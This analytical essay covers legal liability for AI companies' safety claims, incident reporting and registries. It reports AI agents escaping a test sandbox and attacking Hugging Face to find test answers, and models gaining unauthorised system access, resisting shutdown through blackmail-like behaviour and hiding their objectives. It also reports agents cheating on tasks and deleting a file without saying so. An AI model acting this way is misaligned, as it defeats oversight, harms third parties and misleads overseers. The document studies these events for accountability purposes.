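Most investor lawsuits rely on Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general ban on securities fraud, which covers private companies as well as listed ones. The investor must show that a statement was false or misleading, that it was material (a reasonable investor would probably consider it important), and that the speaker intended to deceive or, in most courts, was reckless. The investor must also have relied on the statement and lost money because of it. The SEC doesn't have to prove reliance or loss, and under a related law it can bring some cases for carelessness alone.

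Intent is usually the hardest part to prove. Investors have to set out their evidence of it before the court lets them see the company's internal documents, and the judge dismisses the case unless intent is at least as plausible as an innocent explanation. An outsider who knows only that a model failed will rarely meet that standard. A leaked email or an embedded evaluator's report could provide the missing evidence.

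A safety problem can be material to investors even when the evidence is thin. Matrixx Initiatives made about 70% of its sales from Zicam, a cold remedy. In 2004 the company told investors that reports linking Zicam to a loss of smell were "completely unfounded", although several doctors had already told it about such patients. In 2011 the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected Matrixx's argument that a handful of cases could not matter to investors because it was not statistically significant. By the same reasoning, an AI company could not dismiss three serious incidents as immaterial just because its model had completed millions of tasks.

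The Supreme Court held in 2024 that Rule 10b-5 covers half-truths, which mislead because of what they leave out, but not a company that says nothing on a subject. A company that fails a safety test can generally keep quiet about it, but if it announces that it "tested extensively" and leaves out the failure, it may have broken the rule.

### Praise, opinion, forecast and fact

The wording of a claim affects how easily anyone can sue over it.

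| Statement | How a court would probably treat it | What could make it unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| "We care deeply about safety" | Vague praise | Almost nothing |
| "Our model is safe" | Vague praise or opinion, depending on the context | The company didn't believe it, or hid facts that undercut it |
| "We believe the risk of misuse is low" | Opinion | The same, or the company had hardly looked into the risk |
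| "We tested for X before release" | Fact | There was no such test, or the company left out something crucial about it |
| "We will pause if a model crosses this threshold" | Promise | The company never meant to keep it |
| "Our next model will do a researcher's job" | Forecast | The company knew it was unlikely |

The main ruling on opinions is a 2015 Supreme Court decision involving Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes. Omnicare had told investors that it believed its contracts with drug makers were legal, and the government later sued, alleging kickbacks. The Court held that a sincere opinion isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can mislead if the company omits facts about how it formed that opinion. The Court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having asked a lawyer.

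"We believe the risk of misuse is low" likewise implies that someone looked into the risk. The statement could be misleading if the company had tested for only an afternoon, or if its testers disagreed. A company can protect itself by disclosing gaps in its testing, as xAI did when it called its models' risk low but wrote that it had not evaluated radiological or nuclear capabilities.

Lower courts have been fairly lenient about such omissions. Genzyme, a subsidiary of the drug company Sanofi, sounded confident that the FDA would approve its multiple sclerosis drug Lemtrada, without telling investors that the agency had repeatedly criticised the design of its trials. The FDA rejected the drug in December 2013. An appeals court dismissed the investors' claims in 2016, partly because sophisticated investors know that regulators raise objections during a review. An AI company that called its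 model low-risk while an evaluator was still raising concerns might win on similar grounds.

### Stricter rules for a prospectus

A company is liable for a false statement in its prospectus even if it made an honest mistake. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, a buyer has to show only that the registration statement, which contains the prospectus, misstated a material fact or left out one that the law required. The buyer usually doesn't have to prove intent or reliance. The directors and the banks that sell the shares are liable too, unless they show they investigated with reasonable care.

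Banks that underwrite an AI developer's securities offering have a reason to verify its claims, because they could owe a great deal of money if they miss something. They can also ask for internal documents. But they earn their fees only if the sale goes ahead, and they can more easily confirm that a safety test took place than judge whether it was any good.

US law also gives investors less protection against misleading forecasts. Since 1995, it has shielded many forecasts from investors' lawsuits if the company attaches meaningful warnings, or if the investor can't show that the speaker knew the forecast was false. Congress excluded initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company first sells shares to the public and has no public record for investors to judge it by. A newly listed AI company could therefore have this shield for a forecast it makes on an earnings call, but not for the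 same forecast in its IPO prospectus. A court doctrine called "bespeaks caution" reduces the effect of this exclusion. Under the doctrine, specific warnings can stop a forecast from being misleading, even in an IPO, which gives companies a reason to include many of them.

Section 11 lets a buyer recover at most the difference between the offer price and the share's later value, which favours companies whose shares rise. Suppose a company sells a billion shares at $80 and somebody then exposes a false safety claim in the prospectus. If the price falls from $80 to $72, the buyers could recover up to $8 billion, less any part of the fall that the company can show had another cause. If the price had first risen to $120 and exposure cut it to $100, those shares would lose $20 billion in value, but the buyers could recover nothing under Section 11 because the price would still be above $80.

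Buyers also have to sue within three years of the offering. The Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that they must prove their shares came from the offering, which people who buy after a lockup ends and insiders start selling may be unable to do.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic published its Form S-1, the filing that contains its prospectus, on October 26, 2026. In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) counted about 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Anthropic's risk factors would take nearly five hours to read at an ordinary speed.

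Anthropic presented AI to investors as a technology with enormous promise that needs to be managed well. It wrote that AI could bring cures for major diseases "within reach" and transform the economy more than electricity did, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Its strongest warning was that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but it attributed this concern to people inside and outside the company rather than presenting it as its own estimate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25% (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026).

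Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" to sound like a normal company. Most other commentators found the document strikingly alarming. Both reactions are reasonable, since the warnings were extreme for a prospectus but mild compared with what Amodei has said elsewhere.

Anthropic was more specific about past incidents, disclosing that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, Mills reports, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened somebody's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. It also disclosed that its own and other AI models had behaved in ways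 that resembled blackmail, including attempts to avoid being shut down.

In other passages, Anthropic warned that its models were getting better at concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline", according to Nolan. Its models also do a growing share of its safety research, and a model that misbehaved could undermine that work. Customers who read in a system card that a model passed its safety tests would benefit from reading these passages too, because they affect how far to trust such claims.

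### Which commitments bind Anthropic?

Anthropic's prospectus commits it to fewer precautions than its public statements might suggest. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators on its own but will take its other proposed steps for slowing frontier development only if the whole industry does. Amodei nonetheless announced on November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The delay was voluntary, and investors could not have sued if he had decided against it.

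Anthropic's safety framework has changed in a similar way. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that older versions committed the company to pause if it could not keep risk acceptably low. Version 3.0 replaced that commitment with a weaker arrangement. Version 3.4, published as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has one section of recommendations for the whole industry and others on Anthropic's own safety roadmap and risk reports, including outside review of those reports.

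A company can legally rewrite such a policy whenever it likes. An investor could sue if Anthropic falsely said it was following the policy, and California's SB 53 separately bans such false statements. Neither law makes a company keep a promise it has openly withdrawn.

### Do the warnings inform investors or protect the company?

One view is that liability makes a prospectus more honest than a blog post. A company that hides a known problem may have to repay investors, so it has a reason to disclose what its marketing staff would rather leave out. Anthropic's wording on AI-driven research is some evidence for this view. In August it told the public that AI had "not yet" doubled the speed of its research. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on November 2 the company added to its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its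 own definition of dramatic acceleration. The second statement is more informative, but Anthropic had also made more progress by then and METR had just examined the question, which could also explain the change.

The other view is that risk factors protect the company, because an investor who loses money can't easily complain about a danger that was disclosed in advance. No buyer will sue because a warning was too gloomy, so lawyers have good reason to add more. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) notes that Anthropic even warned that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". The length of the warnings also makes it hard to tell which dangers Anthropic takes most seriously.

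The two views apply to different parts of the document. Investors learn little from a general warning that AI might cause a catastrophe, because Anthropic would probably have included it whether it thought the chance was 1% or 20%. They learn much more from the account of the four models, because it makes factual claims about past events, and Anthropic would be liable if those claims were false.

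Courts have encouraged this kind of detail. In 2021 an appeals court let investors sue Alphabet for describing privacy problems as only a possibility when it already knew that a flaw in its Google+ network had exposed users' data. Alphabet settled the case for $350 million in 2024. Anthropic accordingly wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", according to ABC News.

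Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen found in *Lazy Prices* (2020) that American companies that substantially changed the text of their regular reports later had lower share returns, especially when they had changed the risk factors. Investors mostly did not react when the reports came out. The sentence Anthropic added in November may therefore deserve more study than the many pages that stayed the same.

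### Anthropic's listing and OpenAI's delay

Investors bought the shares despite the warnings. Anthropic (2026) told investors on November 10 to expect a price between $70 and $78. It sold the shares at $83 and raised $81.3 billion, the most in any IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares closed their first day of trading, November 19, at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), but fell below $83 within a week. New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, had urged Anthropic to pause the offering until it resolved concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*.

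OpenAI confidentially filed its own IPO paperwork with the SEC in June 2026 (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). It said then that a listing might "be a while" because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company" (Gizmodo, *‘We Expect It to Leak, So We’re Just Announcing It’*). In August, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that it would list in 2027 or sooner (Dina, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, 2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, then ruled out 2026, citing safety and alignment work (Stan, *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, 2026).

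Altman's reason may be sincere, but the delay also means OpenAI does not yet face Section 11 liability for an IPO prospectus. It still has to obey Rule 10b-5 when it sells shares privately, but an investor who sues under that rule has to prove intent. Because a company can choose when to go public and take on the stricter liability, one that is hiding something would have a reason to wait.

### Penalties for false claims about AI

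The SEC and other agencies have punished several companies for "AI washing", which means exaggerating how much a product uses AI or what the AI can do. The table adds some less typical cases that involved safety.

| Case | What the authorities alleged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delphia, 2024 | An investment adviser said its AI used clients' data to pick investments, but it did not | $225,000 |
| Global Predictions, 2024 | An adviser falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | $175,000 |
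| Pieces Technologies, 2024 | A company misstated how rarely its hospital AI made serious errors | Promises to Texas, no fine |
| Evolv, 2024 | A company exaggerated how well its AI scanners found weapons in schools | Some schools could cancel their contracts, no fine |
| Cruise, 2024 | A robotaxi company left out of a crash report that its car had dragged a pedestrian | $500,000 criminal fine |
| Presto Automation, 2025 | A company hid how often humans helped its AI take restaurant orders | No fine |
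| DoNotPay, 2025 | A company sold a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it worked as well as a human one | $193,000 |
| Nate, 2025 | A founder raised more than $40 million for an AI shopping app that relied on human workers | Criminal charges |
| Tesla, 2026 | California objected that the name "Autopilot" misled drivers | Tesla dropped the name in the state, no fine |

Most of the SEC's cases concerned whether the AI existed or did the work the company said it did, which is relatively easy to establish. Prosecutors alleged that the true automation rate of Nate's app was effectively zero, and that contractors in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand. Investigators can check this by looking at who did the work. They would find it much harder to show that a frontier company had called a risk low without good reason.

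Texas's case against Pieces involved the claim most similar to a frontier company's safety claims. Pieces sold software that summarises hospital patients' records, and it advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. Texas alleged that this was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain how it calculated such figures. A regulator could ask for the same explanation whenever an AI company publishes a safety score.

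The case against DoNotPay relied on a rule that works especially well against inflated claims. Since a 1972 decision about a sunburn remedy made by Pfizer, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has required advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the claim is false or that the advertiser meant to deceive anyone. A company that advertised "our model cannot help anyone build a weapon" after a few hours of testing would break this rule even if the claim turned out to be true. But the penalties are weak, because the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the agency can't use its main route to court to recover customers' money.

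### The states' suits against OpenAI

State attorneys general are testing whether consumer-protection law applies to a frontier company's safety claims. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other states sued it on October 14. According to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either helped with or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. The company also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms.

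These states generally don't have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone, but they will usually have to show that its statements were likely to mislead a reasonable customer. A court may consider how parents or teenagers would understand those statements. "ChatGPT is safe" could therefore be too vague to support an investor's claim but specific enough to support a parent's. OpenAI's reply combines vague praise ("industry-leading") with a factual claim that a court can check ("age-specific protections").

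The states will still have to identify what OpenAI told customers and connect it to what the company knew at the time. A tragic conversation shows that ChatGPT failed in that instance, but not necessarily that OpenAI's description of it was misleading. OpenAI may also have warned users about some of these failures.

A consumer-protection case can cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars. California sued Johnson & Johnson in 2016, alleging that it had concealed the risks of its surgical mesh from doctors and patients. A judge counted every misleading brochure, set of instructions and sales conversation as a separate violation, with a penalty of $1,250 each, and an appeals court set the total at $302 million in 2022. California didn't have to prove that the statements had injured any particular patient.

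ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users by June 2026, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO*. If a court counted one violation for each of a million teenagers in a state, the penalty at the same rate of $1,250 per violation would be $1.25 billion. Judges have a lot of discretion over both the count and the rate, so the actual penalty could be far lower.

### How much does the law deter?

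The penalties for AI washing have been tiny. Delphia and Global Predictions paid $400,000 between them. If an inflated claim had raised Anthropic's offer price by 5%, the company would have brought in about $3.9 billion extra, nearly 10,000 times as much. Large companies risk larger penalties, and a lawsuit can also frighten customers. But no court has yet made a frontier company pay for an inflated safety claim, so executives have little basis for estimating the cost.

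Penalties for misleading safety claims can take many years to arrive, as they did in medicine with the painkiller OxyContin. Purdue Pharma launched the drug in 1996 and was selling more than $1 billion of it a year by 2000. In 2007 the company pleaded guilty to promoting it as less addictive than other painkillers, and Purdue and three executives paid about $635 million. Sales continued, eventually totaling about $35 billion. In November 2025 a court approved the main settlement with the states and other claimants, for $7.4 billion. By then the Sackler family, which owned Purdue, had taken more than $10 billion out of the company, though nearly half of that went to taxes.

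Investors' suits also tend to punish the wrong people. The company or its insurer usually pays the settlement and the executives who made the claim seldom contribute, so much of the cost falls on current shareholders, including some whom the company misled. Criminal charges like those against Nate's founder threaten executives more personally, but prosecutors have to prove intent beyond reasonable doubt.

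Another limitation of securities law is that it counts only investors' losses. The State of AI argues that securities rules assume the worst outcome is financial. Suppose a false safety claim leads to $10 billion of harm to the public, but its exposure cuts the company's value by only $1 billion. Shareholders could recover at most about $1 billion, and people who owned no shares would recover nothing under securities law. Criminal fraud law had a similar result in the Theranos case. The court ordered Holmes and Balwani to repay investors and two retailers but not patients, even though Balwani's jury had also convicted him of defrauding patients.

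Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about the harm its products do to other people. He points out that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which Delaware law requires to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects. He and the charity Oxfam have compiled a register of 103 AI risks, and he found that one of them, the loss of skills among workers who rely on AI, was missing from the prospectus. His proposal would make more of the harm visible, but it would need a penalty for false statements, or companies could fill the document with vague praise.

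Consumer-protection suits can cover users who never owned a share, so the cases against OpenAI matter more for safety claims than most of the SEC's cases. Such suits fit less well when the victim is neither a customer nor an investor, such as a hospital whose computers someone attacks using a model. The hospital might sue for negligence, but it would have to prove that the AI company was careless and that this caused the damage, whatever the company had said about safety.

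## Tracking harm after release

Before anyone can sue over a false safety claim, someone has to notice the harm. Tests before release often miss harm that is rare or slow to appear, or that affects people unlike those in the tests. In a trial of 3,000 patients, there is a 74% chance that nobody will have a side effect that strikes one patient in 10,000. A two-year trial of a hip implant can't show that the implant wears out in its fifth year. In 1999 a trial found that the drug spironolactone saved the lives of people with severe heart failure, and doctors began giving it to patients who were older and less closely monitored than those in the trial. David Juurlink and colleagues (2004) found that among older patients with heart failure in Ontario, hospital admissions for dangerously high potassium, a known side effect, rose from 2.4 to 11 per 1,000.

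Tests before release can miss harm from AI models for three reasons. A failure too rare for testers to see can still happen daily when customers run millions of tasks. People may take months to find a way past a safeguard. Testers are mostly adult specialists, while customers include teenagers and criminals. A company that calls its model safe at release may therefore be reporting its test results honestly, but it is exaggerating if it keeps making that claim after evidence of harm appears.

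### The DePuy hip

DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, began selling its ASR hip outside the US in 2003. Its ball and cup were both metal. One version replaced the whole joint, and the other, a "resurfacing" implant, capped the patient's own bone. DePuy brought the whole-joint version to the US in 2005 through 510(k) clearance, so it did not have to test the new design in a clinical trial. The cup was shallower than most rivals'. If a surgeon set it at a slightly steep angle, the ball wore against the cup's edge and shed particles of cobalt and chromium into the surrounding tissue.

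Australia's surgeons noticed first, because their professional association runs a registry that has covered the whole country since 2002. It records nearly every hip and knee replacement and revision (an operation to replace a failed implant). In 2007 the registry listed the resurfacing version among the implants that were failing unusually often, and in 2008 it added the whole-joint version. DePuy blamed surgeons' technique and kept selling both. In August 2009 the FDA refused to approve the resurfacing version, which, unlike the whole-joint version, needed full approval. DePuy did not publicise the refusal and kept selling the resurfacing version abroad.

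DePuy withdrew the hip from Australia in December 2009, citing falling sales, and recalled it worldwide in August 2010, nearly three years after the registry's first warning. About 93,000 patients had received the implant.

| Version | ASR hips revised within five years | Comparable implants revised within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Whole joint | 9.3% | 3.4% |
| Resurfacing | 10.9% | 4.0% |

Richard de Steiger and colleagues published these Australian figures in 2011. When DePuy announced the recall, it cited British figures of 13% and 12%. The New York Times reported in 2013 that Johnson & Johnson's analysts had estimated in 2011 that 37% of the hips would fail within five years. The company did not tell the public about this estimate. The recall itself may have caused part of the increase, since surgeons began testing patients' blood for metal and probably operated sooner. Johnson & Johnson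 agreed in 2013 to pay about $2.5 billion to some 8,000 American patients.

### How a registry finds a bad implant

A registry compares the number of revisions an implant has needed with the number expected for comparable implants. Suppose a registry has followed 800 patients with a new hip for an average of 18 months, giving 1,200 implant-years. If comparable hips need one revision per 100 implant-years, the expected number is about 12. If there are 30, the new hip is failing at 2.5 times the usual rate. A hip with the usual failure rate would need 30 or more revisions by chance less than once in 100,000 times.

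No single surgeon could have worked this out. A surgeon who had put in 30 of these hips, with a total of 45 implant-years, would see about one revision on average, compared with about half a revision for the same number of ordinary hips over the same time. That surgeon would probably conclude that one patient had been unlucky.

A registry that follows hundreds of products will also raise false alarms. If it tested 500 good implants at the 5% significance level, about 25 would look bad by chance. The Australian registry therefore generally looks for implants whose revision rate is both statistically unusual and at least twice the normal rate. It then checks whether the patients' age or sex explains the difference and asks a panel of surgeons to review the case.

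A registry also makes it possible to test a maker's excuses. If poor technique had caused the ASR's failures, the revisions should have clustered among a few surgeons. And an implant that fails more than twice as often as its rivals when ordinary surgeons use it is worse for patients, even if an expert could make it work.

Device makers help pay for the Australian registry through a levy that the government sets, but they can't choose who runs it or withdraw their products from it. This arrangement resembles the central fund that paid auditors in Gujarat. The registry counts operations but doesn't measure pain, and it can't flag an implant until a fair number have failed. It also couldn't force DePuy to stop selling, and DePuy took three years to act on the evidence the registry made public.

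### Reports that depend on the manufacturer

When DePuy was selling the ASR in the US, the country had no national joint registry and relied mainly on a public FDA database of device problems. A manufacturer that learns its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury has to tell the FDA, usually within 30 days. It also has to report a malfunction that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again. Hospitals have narrower duties, and doctors and patients can report if they wish.

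The database can reveal a problem nobody expected, but it doesn't record how many people use each device. Fifty reports could mean a device is dangerous, or that a million people use it. Reports can also arrive late. Alexander Everhart and colleagues (2025) examined 4.4 million manufacturer reports from 2019 to 2022 and found that about 71% arrived within 30 days, while about 9% took more than six months.

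From the late 1990s, the FDA let some manufacturers send periodic summaries of well-known problems instead of individual reports, and it kept the summaries out of the public database. This was meant to save reviewers from reading thousands of near-identical forms, a sensible aim that did not require secrecy. Kaiser Health News revealed the scale of the programme in March 2019. For surgical staplers, the public database showed 84 reports of harm or malfunction in 2016, while manufacturers had sent nearly 10,000 malfunction reports through the programme. A surgeon who checked the public database would have badly underestimated the problem. The FDA ended the programme that year and released 5.7 million of the old reports.

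Philips shows what can happen when a manufacturer decides which complaints to report. In June 2021 it recalled millions of breathing machines, most of them for people with sleep apnoea, because their soundproofing foam could crumble and patients could inhale the particles. ProPublica and the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette reported in 2023 that Philips had held back more than 3,700 complaints over 11 years. According to the FDA, the company had filed only 30 reports about the foam between 2011 and April 2021. By the end of 2023 the agency had received more than 116,000 reports, including 561 that mentioned a death.

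Most of the increase in reports about Philips's sleep apnoea machines came from publicity, which prompted patients to report and lawyers to look for clients. Philips maintains that later tests found the foam in the machines unlikely to cause appreciable harm. The reports can't show whether it is right, because many people with sleep apnoea are ill for other reasons. Philips agreed in 2024 to pay $1.1 billion to settle American injury claims without admitting fault. A registry that recorded every user's health would have let researchers compare Philips users with users of other makers' machines.

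### What AI companies have to report

AI incident-reporting laws resemble the FDA's database more than the Australian registry. According to the American Enterprise Institute, California, New York and Illinois have enacted them for frontier developers. California's SB 53 generally gives a company 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours when its law takes effect in January 2027.

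The EU's code of practice gives companies that signed it two days to report that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights or property.

The public has seen very little of what companies have filed. California exempts the reports from its public-records law, and its first annual summary, which will leave out company details, is due in January 2027. The EU's code does not require the European Commission to publish the reports it receives. Volunteers and researchers maintain public lists such as the AI Incident Database, but they work mostly from news stories, so they tend to miss incidents that journalists don't report.

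California's definition of an incident is also narrow. It covers certain deaths and injuries, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A near miss usually doesn't count, whereas a device maker would have to report a malfunction that hurt nobody but might well hurt someone if it happened again.

### The attack on Hugging Face

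In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a test environment that was supposed to keep them off the open internet, and attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face. They were looking for answers to the test. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, write that about 1,200 agents, or copies of the models at work on the test, collaborated through a message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, adds that the models also broke into four accounts on other services. The two articles together give this sequence:

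| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A second team found related activity after an automated alert |
| July 5 | An outage on the message board set off a security incident at OpenAI |
| July 9–13 | The models attacked Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |
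| July 18–19 | OpenAI staff began to see signs that their agents had escaped |
| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible |

Jackson and Ford date the hack to Saturday, July 11. That fits Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which describes an intruder moving through several internal systems over a weekend.

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack before OpenAI, the developer, did. It detected the intrusion with its own monitoring, told law enforcement, and went public a week after the attack began. It knew that an AI system was responsible but not whose. OpenAI, which had the records that could have answered this, came forward 12 days after the attack began and about eight weeks after one of its teams saw the first warning sign. Forlini cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not realise its models were involved until Hugging Face had gone public.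 Different teams at OpenAI had several pieces of the evidence and did not put them together in time, but nothing in this sequence suggests that the company was hiding the attack. If the models had broken into a target with weaker monitoring, the public might have learned of the attack much later, or not at all.

It is harder to say which safety claim the attack disproved. OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework required safeguards before release for models with "High" dangerous capabilities, but required them during development only for models at the higher "Critical" level. OpenAI did not clearly promise in the framework that a model still in the laboratory would be under control, though readers could easily assume it was. About 95% of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had not released. A month later the company announced that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for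 hacking, and paused some internal work on it, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state did not consider the attack serious enough to meet the threshold in its reporting law, SB 53. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the law, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Ziosi and colleagues also expect California to need fuller reports on serious incidents. The attack looks like a cybersecurity breach under the EU's code, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting one. But the EU's duties apply to models that a company puts on the European market, so it is debatable whether they cover an unreleased model.

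OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. After the attack, it asked California to extend the law to require companies to monitor models for such incidents during training and testing. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes the company as saying that its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and reports that an outside expert suspects rivals would find the same rules harder to afford. OpenAI may want both to prevent such incidents and to gain an advantage over rivals. In either case, the proposal would close the gap that the attack exposed.

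OpenAI also invited three researchers from METR and Redwood Research to investigate. They had six days and so much material that they relied on one of the models involved in the incident to read much of it. OpenAI limited them to the period from June 26 to July 13, although the activity had begun weeks earlier and continued afterwards, and it did not let them use the unreleased model. OpenAI may have had good reasons for each limit. Its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes the attack as the most severe activity of its kind that the company has identified from its models. How reassuring that is depends on how thoroughly OpenAI has searched, which nobody outside the company can measure.

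### Gray Swan's tracker

On December 1, 2026, Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of AI models' behaviour. It has 17 benchmarks, including one for the kind of cheating that led to the Hugging Face attack. The company gives an agent ordinary tasks and counts how often it takes a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task or does something it shouldn't. In one case, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and didn't report it.

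*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test that Gray Swan runs with 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments. Gray Swan repeats each variant five times and has tested 20 models.

| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
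| Google Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom models is far too large to be luck. Small differences are less reliable, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. A model's rank also depends on the hazard. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting hidden instructions planted in web pages or documents, while attackers given 15 tries succeeded 94.3% of the time against a model from the chipmaker Nvidia.

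Gray Swan earns money from some of the companies it ranks. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gray Swan helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test models before release, and that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the start-up Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 of prizes in a contest that began in October. Zico Kolter, one of Gray Swan's founders, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and later became chair of its safety committee. OpenAI's models came first in the cheating test. Gray Swan says that it pays for the public tests itself and follows a written conflict-of-interest policy. The results don't seem to favour customers in general, because a Google model came last, and Nvidia, whose model did badly, is working with Gray Swan on 12 more benchmarks. Outsiders can download the data but can't rerun the tests, because Gray Swan keeps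 the test items private so that developers can't train on them.

Unlike incident reports, the tracker covers a known number of attempts. In a later contest that Gray Swan ran in November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to get past the safeguards of 26 models, and 157,308 attempts (2.8%) succeeded. But contestants are not typical users, and a simulated office differs from a real one, so the tracker is closer to a crash test than to a record of accidents. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models may cheat less than those that attacked Hugging Face, or the test may not resemble a project in which a thousand agents work together for weeks.

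### What an AI registry would count

A registry for AI would need to record how much people use each model. Suppose model A has caused 40 known break-ins over 400 million tasks, and model B has caused 10 over 20 million. That is one break-in per 10 million tasks for A and one per 2 million for B, so B's rate is five times as high even though A has caused more break-ins in total. SB 53 requires companies to report some incidents but not the number of tasks their models perform.

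The registry would also need to track a kind of failure that people can recognise. A hip revision is easy to count because the patient has to go to hospital, where the surgeon records the operation whoever is to blame. Many AI failures produce no such record, and a user who gets subtly bad advice may never find out. Unauthorised access to a computer system would be a practical place to start because both the victim and the developer should have records of it. The registry would need both sets of records. In the Hugging Face attack, Hugging Face could see the damage but needed OpenAI, which had not seen it, to identify the model.

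With good records, an AI registry could work much faster than the Australian one. Suppose comparable models cause one such failure per million tasks and a new model causes 2.5. At ten million tasks a day, the new model would cause about 25 failures a day, compared with the 10 expected from an ordinary model. An ordinary model would cause 25 or more on only about one day in 20,000. The registry could therefore issue a warning within a week, before the developer had replaced the model.

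The data would have to go to someone other than the developer, because a developer that controls the count can do what Philips did with its complaints. California's Office of Emergency Services already receives incident reports and could also collect monthly usage figures, or the state could charge developers a levy to fund an independent body. The auditors that Illinois will require from 2028 could compare the figures with the companies' logs. Usage figures are commercially sensitive, but a registry could publish failure rates without them. Sharing customers' conversations would raise a more serious privacy problem, though hospitals share data on patients' operations under strict rules. Models with published weights would mostly go untracked, since their developers can't see who runs them.

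An AI registry might also make developers look worse for searching their logs for misbehaviour, because they will find more of it than rivals that don't search. In Australia, the surgeon who replaces a failed hip reports it, so DePuy could not improve its figures by looking less carefully. To avoid penalising AI developers that search, the registry's own staff could run the same search on a random sample of every developer's logs.

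## Proving that the tested model is the one in use

A registry can count a model's failures only if its records show which model each customer was using. Evaluators have a similar problem, because even a careful safety test of one product is weak evidence about another. PIP showed its certifier paperwork for medical-grade silicone but filled most of its implants with something cheaper, and Theranos ran its proficiency samples on other makers' machines. An AI company could make a similar switch by editing a configuration file, and its customers would probably not notice.

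### How the two can differ

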